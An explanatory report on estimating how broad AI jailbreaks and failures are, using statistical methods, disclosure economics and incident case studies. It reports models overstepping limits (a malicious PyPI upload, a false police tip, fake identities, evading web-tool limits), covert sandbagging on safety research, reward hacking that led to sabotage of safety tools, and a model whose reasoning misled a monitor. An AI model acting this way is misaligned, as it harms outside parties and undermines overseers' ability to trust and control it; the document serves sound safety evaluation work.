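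Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, though a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the most effective prompt would work more than half the time.

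A forecast that can be off by a factor of ten or more is crude, but it is much better than reporting only "0 out of 1,000". Developers can calculate these probabilities directly from their own models with little compute, while outsiders usually have to sample thousands of answers. A developer that calls a jailbreak narrow could therefore publish how close its best failed variants came to working and how fast that figure was rising.

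### Why random tests don't limit an attacker who searches

Jones and colleagues studied attackers who keep drawing prompts from the same source and never learn from the results, but real attackers do learn. A combination lock with four wheels has 10,000 settings, so a random guess opens it 0.01% of the time. A tester who tries 300 random settings without success can correctly report that at most about 1% of settings work. But if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief who listens for the clicks needs at most 40 tries, ten per wheel.

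A jailbreaker can use partial answers and changes in the wording of refusals to guide further attempts. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes in the large automated test of Fable 5. A short guided search may succeed even when a thousand random variants have all failed.

The rule of three does apply to searches if the tester samples attackers instead of prompts. If ten separate teams each search for 40 hours and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such team would succeed is 26%, by the same arithmetic as for the ten families. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 teams, which hardly any developer could arrange. Claims about skilled attackers will usually rest on much weaker evidence than claims about random variants. Claims based on such searches also apply only to attackers with similar skill, time and access.

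### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Testers who do find successful attacks can use them to estimate what they have missed. Suppose they collect 200 successes and sort them by type, and six types appear only once. If any one of the 200 had been found last, it would have been of a new type only if its type was one of those six. So about 6/200, or 3%, of further successes should be of a type nobody has seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

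The 3% is a share of successes, not attempts, so if 2% of attempts succeed, a new type should turn up about once in 1,700 attempts. We also can't tell from the 3% how many types remain, since one type or a hundred very rare ones could account for it. With a sample of only 200, the worst-case guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) places the estimate within 36 percentage points of the true share at 95% confidence, although the estimate is normally much closer.

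*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to software security. It compares testing a program to surveying insects in a rainforest, where the species seen once or twice provide most of the information about the species nobody has seen. The tests used a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many semi-random inputs to try to crash it. After 12 hours on an image-processing library, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 of the program's possible paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 / 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was below one in a million.

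No input had crashed the program. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one. A tester who has found no crashes can report this limit, which is more useful than reporting only that none have occurred yet.

Böhme notes that such claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Forecasts can also fail when the search adapts. Ten minutes into one run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for minute 15 was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had used earlier results to choose new inputs. Human red-teamers adapt far more than a fuzzer does, so a week of red-teaming that finds no new failures is poor evidence that the next week will find none.

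Red-teamers can also unintentionally distort the estimate. A tester who finds one reliable jailbreak and uses it 1,000 more times turns 6/200 into 6/1,200, and the estimate falls from 3% to 0.5% without any new searching. If the report lists each type of jailbreak only once, as most reports do, the estimate is 100%, because every type then appears exactly once. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes a similar point about bug reports. Its bound for ordinary users needs counts of how often users met each bug. A fuzzer's counts can't replace these, because they reflect the fuzzer's randomness and not how people use the program.

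### When to stop

A tester who checks the estimate after every attempt and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of luck. Luck can also produce a run with no successes. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a fix with 300 variants each and publishes the run that had no successes. If 1% of variants work against each version, each run has about a 5% chance of having no successes, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will have none.

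*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound on the probability that the next test reveals a new type of failure. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks it. The researchers tried it on real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have contained a new type of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that this figure was below 10%. So even a modest guarantee about unknown failures can take thousands of tests if there are many rare types.

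Li and colleagues also adapted the method for an imperfect automatic grader with occasional checks. This reduced the number of verified grades from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Their guarantee treats all failures alike, and they warn that it can't protect against an extremely unlikely but catastrophic failure. This is a serious limit for jailbreaks, since one rare type may matter more than all the common ones together.

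### What two teams' overlap can reveal

Good–Turing estimates how often new types will appear. Testers can estimate how many types there are with capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists catch and tag some fish, release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have tags. If few do, the lake probably holds many fish.

Suppose one red team finds 20 families of working variants and another finds 15, with five in common. The second team found five of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the families that exist, there are 15 × 4 = 60 in total. The two teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 of them, so about 30 are still undiscovered. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, lowers the estimated total to 55.

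The method assumes that the set of families stays the same, that the teams work independently, that every family is equally easy to find, and that testers can tell when two finds are the same. Red-teaming can violate all four assumptions. Developers patch the model between searches, teams read the same public jailbreaks, those jailbreaks are also the easiest to find, and there is no agreed test for whether two jailbreaks belong to one family. If the teams recognise only three of their five matches, the estimate rises from 60 to 100. Biologists face the same problem when they identify animals by DNA. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how lab errors create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, which inflates the count.

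Shared knowledge instead makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 60 families, and ten are so well known that both teams find them. Among the other 50, one team finds ten and the other finds five, with one in common. The totals are again 20 and 15, but the overlap is now 11, so the estimate is 20 × 15 / 11, or about 27. The teams have already seen 24, so they would conclude that they were nearly finished when 36 families were still undiscovered.

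Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how badly this can go wrong in a different setting, using capture–recapture to count actions by AI agents that were missing from incomplete logs. When the two logs lost records in the same outage, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low. The failed estimates themselves showed no sign of the problem. Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agents had changed by the end, raised the number of runs in which the interval contained the true number to 269 of 277. Theodoro excluded 23 other runs because of problems with their data.

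Red teams tend to start from the same public attacks, so developers should usually treat a capture–recapture estimate as a minimum. The second red team should work as differently as possible from the first, for example by running an automated search if the first team worked by hand.

### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can't do any of these calculations with a sentence such as "we tested variants and found the issue to be narrow". They need six pieces of information. The entries below describe an invented test in which every variant failed:

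| What to publish | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Variant families | 40 families, with a general description of each; 12 hidden from the people who built the fix | To count independent tests and notice missing kinds |
| Numbers tried | 30 variants per family, one attempt each, no successes | To calculate an upper bound |
| Effort | Six testers, 240 hours in total | To compare the search with what an attacker could afford |
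| Access | Ordinary accounts with bans switched off; no view of the classifier's verdicts | To judge which attackers the result covers |
| Grader | Two specialists, who caught 19 of 20 harmful answers planted as a check | To correct the bound for missed successes |
| Stopping rule | 40 families, fixed in advance; results for all earlier versions of the fix included | To rule out a lucky run |

The first two rows imply a bound of about 0.25% if all 1,200 variants were independent and about 7% if only the 40 families were. A critic who thinks the variants were near-copies can use the higher figure, and the developer can publish evidence for a lower one. Correcting for the one in 20 harmful answers that the graders missed barely changes either figure.

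The choice of grader can matter much more than that, as it did for the past-tense attacks. Developers should therefore have an outside specialist regrade a sample of the answers, including some that the original grader marked as harmless.

Developers can publish all of this without printing a working prompt. An attacker learns very little from "30 paraphrases and 30 translations, all of which failed".

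## How is scope checked when a model misbehaves without an attacker?

A model can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it, for example by breaking into a real company's server during an exercise against a fictional company. Testers then have to find out how often the model does such things and in which situations, because they have no jailbreak to reword or try on other tasks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 separates "pervasive" from "context-dependent" misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer didn't intend. Pervasive misalignment affects most of what the model does, so a modest sample of its work should reveal it, but testers can miss the context-dependent kind if they never create the situation that triggers it. Anthropic acknowledges that some context-dependent forms may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect".

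### Searching old transcripts

Developers can search transcripts of past tests for misbehaviour that nobody noticed at the time. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

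Anthropic found these incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out some transcripts that belonged in that group. In August, staff preparing material for outside investigators came across them and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude's review of these found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

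The second search was much better than the first because it didn't depend on Anthropic guessing correctly which exercises had internet access. It found all four known incidents, but that is only a weak check. A scan that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who built this search already knew what the four looked like.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine this reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the incidents reliably.

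### A false murder tip

The wider search had not ruled out milder cases, and Anthropic disclosed some on October 9. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

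In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, claiming to remember someone near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

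Anthropic came across the tip in its own test logs on September 28, ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

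Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. This is fair for the false tip, which wasted no detective's time because it ended up in a spam folder. But Anthropic had nothing to do with that, so the low impact of the known cases is poor evidence about what the next false tip would do.

Anthropic also says that most of the cases are forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. If that's right, several of the groups come from one habit in different settings, so the failure is broader than any single group.

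The results of a search depend heavily on what it looks for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a scan of recent internal tests for cases where a model escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, or benefited from a faulty one. The scan found that models had used faulty sandboxes, but it found no resulting break-ins elsewhere. Such a scan could easily miss the police tip, because that test deliberately sent the model to live websites and the model had no need to escape. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, so it evidently wasn't sure in October that the monitoring did.

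### What METR saw in the unpublished version

Outsiders can rarely search a developer's logs, so they usually have to rely on the developer's description of them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report on behalf of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. They read the internal version, which contains examples Anthropic withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

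Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the report, not the logs behind it, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback didn't change their conclusions. Despite these limits, a reader who relied on the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, along with any statement that it had found only a few minor cases.

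METR is also investigating the four cybersecurity incidents under a separate agreement, which gives it access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. With this access, investigators can judge scope much better, because they can look for cases that Anthropic didn't select.

### Rerunning realistic conversations

Logs only cover situations that happened to arise. In Anthropic's first search, six runs contained an attack on a real system, or about four for every 100,000 transcripts. But when Anthropic recreated the main features of the PyPI incident, in an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Both rates can be right, because the first covers all the exercises and the second covers one model in one kind of exercise.

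Before releasing a model, OpenAI estimates how often the model's replies will break OpenAI's rules in ordinary use. It calls its method deployment simulation. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes the final reply from each and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then labels the replacements that break the rules. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI did this with conversations from GPT-5.5 and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a service that produced 100 million replies a day would produce about 8,600 violations a day.

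The simulation predicted about the same overall level of violations as for GPT-5.5. But it predicted that rule-breaking sexual content would rise from about 50 to 70 replies per 100,000, and that bad responses on mental health would fall from about 30 to 20. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for testing many categories. At that threshold, about one category in ten would seem to have changed even if none had.

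To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rerun its own conversations and compared the estimated rates with the rates in the original replies. The median error was a factor of 1.2. With an error of that size, a simulated rate of 10 violations per 100,000 means a real rate of about 8.3 or 12. Half the categories had larger errors, mostly the rare ones, where a few more or fewer cases change the rate a lot.

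The 1.2 measures how well the rerun imitates the real service. It doesn't establish how accurate a forecast for a new model will be, because people may use the new model differently. OpenAI made forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but it has since changed its method too much to compare those forecasts fairly with what happened.

Deployment simulation is good at finding common failures in ordinary chat, where a developer might otherwise test only the requests it had thought of. OpenAI's sample excludes conversations with images and conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The new model also writes only the last reply, so the method can miss failures that develop through the model's own earlier choices. In the PyPI incident, for example, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and decided on the malicious package in the first 70.

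### Changing one feature at a time

Testers can also change one thing at a time in reruns, as they do in a variant search. Anthropic stopped the PyPI transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, edited the evidence the model saw, and let it continue from there many times.

In some reruns, the researchers added evidence that the model was on the real internet, such as genuine-looking security certificates. Mythos 5 then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Yet it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the new evidence. A line stating that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

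The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% of the time when it took one more turn after reading it, and 40% of the time after three more turns. It never stopped without a reminder. A tester who tried only the first arrangement might report that the model respects limits once someone states them, and would miss how much less often it stopped a few turns later.

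These reruns began partway through a transcript, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already started. Anthropic thinks this tendency to continue contributed to the original behaviour, but the percentages may not apply to a model starting the same task from the beginning.

Comparing matched tasks can reveal a failure that is invisible in any single transcript. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially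 no gap.

Someone who saw only the 10% would probably conclude that the tasks were hard. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behaviour, so searching the logs with them would have found little.

The comparison shows that the framing mattered, but "safety research" may not accurately describe where the problem occurs. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the work involved tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many such tasks.

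A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by adding safety tasks that raise no ethical doubts and capabilities tasks that do. If the doubts are the cause, Astra should work normally on these safety tasks and badly on these capabilities tasks. The failure would then leave much of safety research unaffected but extend to some work outside it. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not find exactly what caused it.

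### One incident, two developers

On July 25, 2026, UK AISI began a routine test in which AI agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute had switched off the models' cyber classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The institute told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the internet. Three days later, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

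UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the actions included creating fake online identities and trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the project's developer refused the code and that UK AISI found no resulting harm.

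OpenAI stresses that only two of the 19 events involved its model. In one, Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, but the setup didn't work.

Sol may have been a minor participant, since it took only two of the 19 actions, but that share doesn't show how often it misbehaves. Its rate depends on how many runs it had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The remaining affected run must have been Sol's, and it was one of 79 that used other models. OpenAI doesn't say how many of those 79 runs were Sol's. If 40 were, its rate was 2.5%, but if only five were, its rate was 20%, about the same as Mythos 5's.

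Both companies could also argue that the test setting was unusual. OpenAI says the test conditions "did not reflect ordinary deployment". That is true of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version runs with the classifiers that the institute had switched off. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because the organisations that use it also get it without Fable 5's classifiers.

UK AISI responded by scanning about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour and building new simulations. On September 28, it reported that in these simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A reader who took "two of 19" to mean that this was mostly another company's problem would not have expected that result from OpenAI's next model. At Anthropic, such behaviour seems to have become less common.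 In its recreation of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

On October 23 the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation into Mythos 5's conduct in the July test. The institute couldn't tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The same uncertainty affects the simulations. In Anthropic's recreation, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

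A model that attacks only what it believes to be simulated may be fairly safe if it can tell simulated systems from real ones. Mythos 5 failed to do this in the PyPI incident. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of a real system about 1% of the time.

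### When a narrow cause has broad effects

Anthropic wrote that Claude's actions in its four incidents "remained within a narrow scope", because the models never tried to do anything except solve the exercise. "Narrow" here describes the models' aims, but the incidents involved four different models and, in the PyPI case, machines at many outside organisations. Anthropic also thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be true, but Anthropic made this prediction without knowing the cause. It looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one.

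Research on emergent misalignment is a reason to be careful with such predictions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a few selected questions and about 6% on a larger set that the researchers fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did so.

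In a matched comparison, another copy of the model learned from the same flawed code, but in these examples the user had requested it for a computer security class. That copy didn't become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code can't have been the whole cause. The apparent intention behind it probably mattered too.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, including in very small models. All these researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, which a developer wouldn't do. But an Anthropic study from November 2025 found something similar in a more realistic setting. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes how an experimental model, trained on coding tasks used in developing Claude, began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging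 safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. The study traced the change to reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score on a task.

A developer that discovers a model cheating on programming tasks therefore can't assume that the problem is confined to programming. It also needs to test the model on unrelated tasks, and even that may not be enough. Betley and colleagues trained one version of a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions that contained the phrase, but otherwise seemed normal. Testers who didn't know the phrase could have rerun thousands of ordinary conversations and found nothing wrong.

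## Do developers understate how far a failure reaches?

A developer usually has better evidence about a failure's scope than anyone else, because it has the logs, the model without its safeguards, and a record of what its testers tried. It also has the most to lose if the scope is wide.

### What a developer loses by admitting breadth

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that confirming a universal jailbreak is embarrassing for developers, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside red-teaming. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers, and Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

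Developers also have lawsuits to worry about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks could "later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but later backed away from the bill. This is decent evidence that developers think about liability, but it doesn't show that liability makes them ignore reports.

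A broad failure also needs a broad fix, which blocks more harmless requests. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and concedes that they can get in the way of harmless users. Suppose a coding model receives a million requests a day, and 200 of them use some form of a new jailbreak. A filter for the reported wording might stop 60 of the 200 and also block 50 harmless requests. A filter for the whole family might stop 190 and block 5,000 harmless ones. A developer that has called the jailbreak narrow can defend the narrower filter much more easily than one that has called it broad.

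The worst case is losing the product, as Anthropic did for nearly three weeks with Fable 5. A penalty on that scale can make the temptation to understate stronger. Suppose a developer discovers that a jailbreak is broad. If it says so, it loses P. If it calls the jailbreak narrow, it loses nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability c. It then loses P plus an extra penalty E for having misled people. Honesty is cheaper only if

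P < c(P + E), which means E > P(1 − c)/c

If the chance of discovery is one in five, the extra penalty has to be more than four times P. That means more than $4 million if admitting breadth costs $1 million. If admitting it costs $500 million in lost sales, the extra penalty has to exceed $2 billion, which few regulators could impose. Better detection helps a lot, because at c = 0.5 the extra penalty only has to exceed P.

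No published study seems to test whether AI developers understate how far a failure reaches, and what followed the Fable 5 suspension partly suggests otherwise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic then opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks that anyone can use without a confidentiality agreement. Reporters may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Its programme for jailbreaks on biological, chemical and similar weapons is still closed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. But the suspension followed a report by Amazon, so it gave developers a reason to hear about flaws before the government does. A suspension that followed a developer's own admission would encourage them to keep quiet.

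### Why silence can give a firm away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that firms should find it hard to hide bad news. Milgrom's later survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), describes a furnace salesman who displays a chart on which one furnace has the lower lifetime cost. A sensible customer wonders which charts the salesman chose not to show.

Suppose a jailbreak unlocks between one and ten groups of harmful tasks, with each number equally likely. Everyone knows that the developer has measured the number. It can prove the number or say nothing, but it can't lie. If all developers kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 5.5, so developers with a five or lower would do better to publish. Outsiders would then assume that a silent developer has between six and ten, or 8 on average, so developers with a six or a seven would publish too.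 That would leave eight to ten, so the eights would publish, and then the nines. Only developers with a ten would stay silent, and outsiders could infer their number.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this breaks down when outsiders can't tell whether the firm has the information. Suppose only half of developers have measured the breadth, and the rest have no way to prove that they haven't. Developers who know their number now publish it if it is six or lower and hide it if it is seven or higher. The silent group consists of the half who never measured, whose average is 5.5, and the fifth of all developers who measured and are hiding a number that averages 8.5:

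(0.5 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 8.5) / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 6.4

A developer whose jailbreak unlocks all ten groups can keep quiet, and outsiders will guess that it unlocks about six. If outsiders were 90% sure that the developer had measured the number, only results of nine or ten would stay hidden, and outsiders would guess about eight.

Dye wasn't writing about AI, so applying the model to jailbreaks is an extrapolation. A developer that receives a jailbreak report may or may not run a variant search, and outsiders usually can't see which. If it says "We know of no wider form", they can't tell whether it never looked or made three half-hearted attempts. On this reasoning, a developer that has to show it searched will find it much harder to hide bad findings by seeming not to have looked, even if nobody forces it to publish what it found.

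In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm has information, but a developer can choose not to look for it. On Dye's assumptions alone, the developer would want to look, because it could search in secret, then publish good news or withhold bad news. But a search leaves evidence, such as documents that a court might demand and employees who know the answer. If the risk from that evidence outweighs the hope of good news, the developer doesn't search and can then say, truthfully, that it has no evidence of variants.

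The theory also assumes that firms never lie and that outsiders are suspicious of silence. But "narrow" is vague enough that a developer can apply it to a fairly broad vulnerability without quite lying, and many readers don't find a company's silence suspicious.

### Companies that kept quiet about break-ins

Dye's pattern does seem to occur when companies suffer cyberattacks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018) summarises a study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne of attacks on publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015. Share prices fell by an average of 0.7% in the month after a company promptly announced an attack, compared with 3.6% when the company kept quiet and somebody else revealed it. Amir, Levi and Livne estimate from this gap that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has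 happened.

Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the damage. Concealment can't be the whole explanation, because the hidden attacks also scored worse on an index based on the type of data and number of records stolen. But severe attacks are harder to keep secret, since they leave more victims and more stolen data in circulation. The hidden attacks that came to light are probably worse than hidden attacks in general, so the study may exaggerate the difference.

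Amir, Levi and Livne think fear of being sued is probably the real reason companies hide attacks. Yet in their study, companies in high-tech industries, which they treat as more exposed to lawsuits, were more likely to disclose attacks.

In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged four companies over what they had told investors about break-ins linked to SolarWinds, a maker of network software. Avaya had said the intruder accessed a "limited number" of its email messages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Tech Firms Over Misleading SolarWinds Hack Disclosures*, Avaya knew the intruder had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Unisys described such attacks as hypothetical although it knew of two that had taken gigabytes of its data. Two SEC commissioners dissented, and Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*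 reports that they considered the missing details immaterial.

Avaya's statement is much like calling a jailbreak narrow. It may have been accurate about the emails, but it still understated the breach to investors. But the SEC chose which companies to charge, so the four cases are weak evidence of how common such understatement is.

### How vendors score their own software flaws

Software has better statistics, because vendors and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) often score the same flaw on the same scale from 0 to 10. If vendors habitually played down flaws in their own products, their scores should be lower than the NVD's.

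Vendors and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) often score the same flaw differently. Cybersecurity Help's *Conflicting vulnerability scores can affect patch prioritization, researchers warn* describes a count by the security firm VulnCheck, in which 56% of about 25,000 flaws had conflicting scores from the vendor and the NVD. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) found that scores differed for 61% of about 44,000 flaws that both the NVD and another organisation had scored. Vendors' odds of disagreeing with the NVD were 1.9 times those of other scorers.

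It is less clear whether vendors score higher or lower than the NVD. Zhang and colleagues write that vendors who disagree with the NVD tend to score about 1.2 points higher, which would be the opposite of understating. But the 1.2 comes from a regression with a constant of about −1.5, so it compares vendors with other scorers, not with the NVD. Adding the two gives about −0.3, which suggests vendors' scores are close to the NVD's or slightly below. The regression also explains only 12% of the variation in the gaps, so it is a poor guide to any single vendor.

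A vendor's lower severity scores don't necessarily mean that it understates its flaws. Open Source Security's *broken vulnerability severities* (2020) found that Red Hat's scores were generally lower than the NVD's for the same flaws. It attributes the gap to the NVD's caution and Red Hat's better knowledge of its own products. Interviews by Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. NVD analysts said they may assume the worst case when a description lacks key information, and some Linux distributors switch on protections that make a flaw harder to exploit. Disagreement also fell after January 2025, when descriptions became longer, as one would expect if missing information had caused much of it.

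The independent score isn't always right either. For a 2019 flaw in runC, a tool that runs programs in isolated containers, Red Hat and SUSE rated the attack complex, while the NVD and Canonical rated it simple. Two analysts who had carried out the attack agreed it was simple. They also found that it required administrator rights inside the container, but all four organizations had scored it as needing lower privileges.

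First estimates of severity can be too low even when nobody gains from it. Croft, Babar and Li (2021), in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, studied ten years of flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla makes Firefox, and its security team often rated flaws as more severe than the first bug reports had. Croft and colleagues link the low first ratings to the expertise of the person reporting. Among ten flaws fixed in one release, Mozilla's team ranked three as more serious than the National Vulnerability Database did and two as less serious.

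These studies give little support to the idea that software vendors systematically underrate their own flaws, but they are only partly reassuring about AI developers. This is because a severity score isn't a claim about breadth, and outsiders can often examine flawed software, whereas hardly anyone outside the company can examine an unpublished jailbreak.

### How Okta's 1% became nearly everyone

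In autumn 2023 an intruder got into the customer support system of Okta, which manages logins for more than 18,000 organisations. On November 3, Okta's chief security officer reported the results of its investigation in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). "Having finalized our investigation", he wrote, Okta could confirm that the intruder had accessed files associated with 134 customers, less than 1% of its customers.

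On November 29 Okta announced that the intruder had also taken contact details for all users of that support system. Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) explains that Okta found this out by recreating the reports the intruder ran and noticing that one file the intruder downloaded was larger than the version from Okta's first investigation. The larger file contained the full list of support users. The only customers unaffected were some with government security requirements, who had a separate support system.

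The two figures describe different harms. Some of the 134 customers' files contained session tokens, which let the intruder take over live logins at five companies. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports that for nearly 97% of the users in the wider group, the only contact information exposed was a name and an email address. That is useful for phishing, especially since many of these users were administrators, but the harm is much milder. Okta later said that an outside forensics firm had found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had already determined. So the figure for the more serious harm seems to have been correct, but Okta had left more than 99% of its customers with the impression that the breach hadn't affected them.

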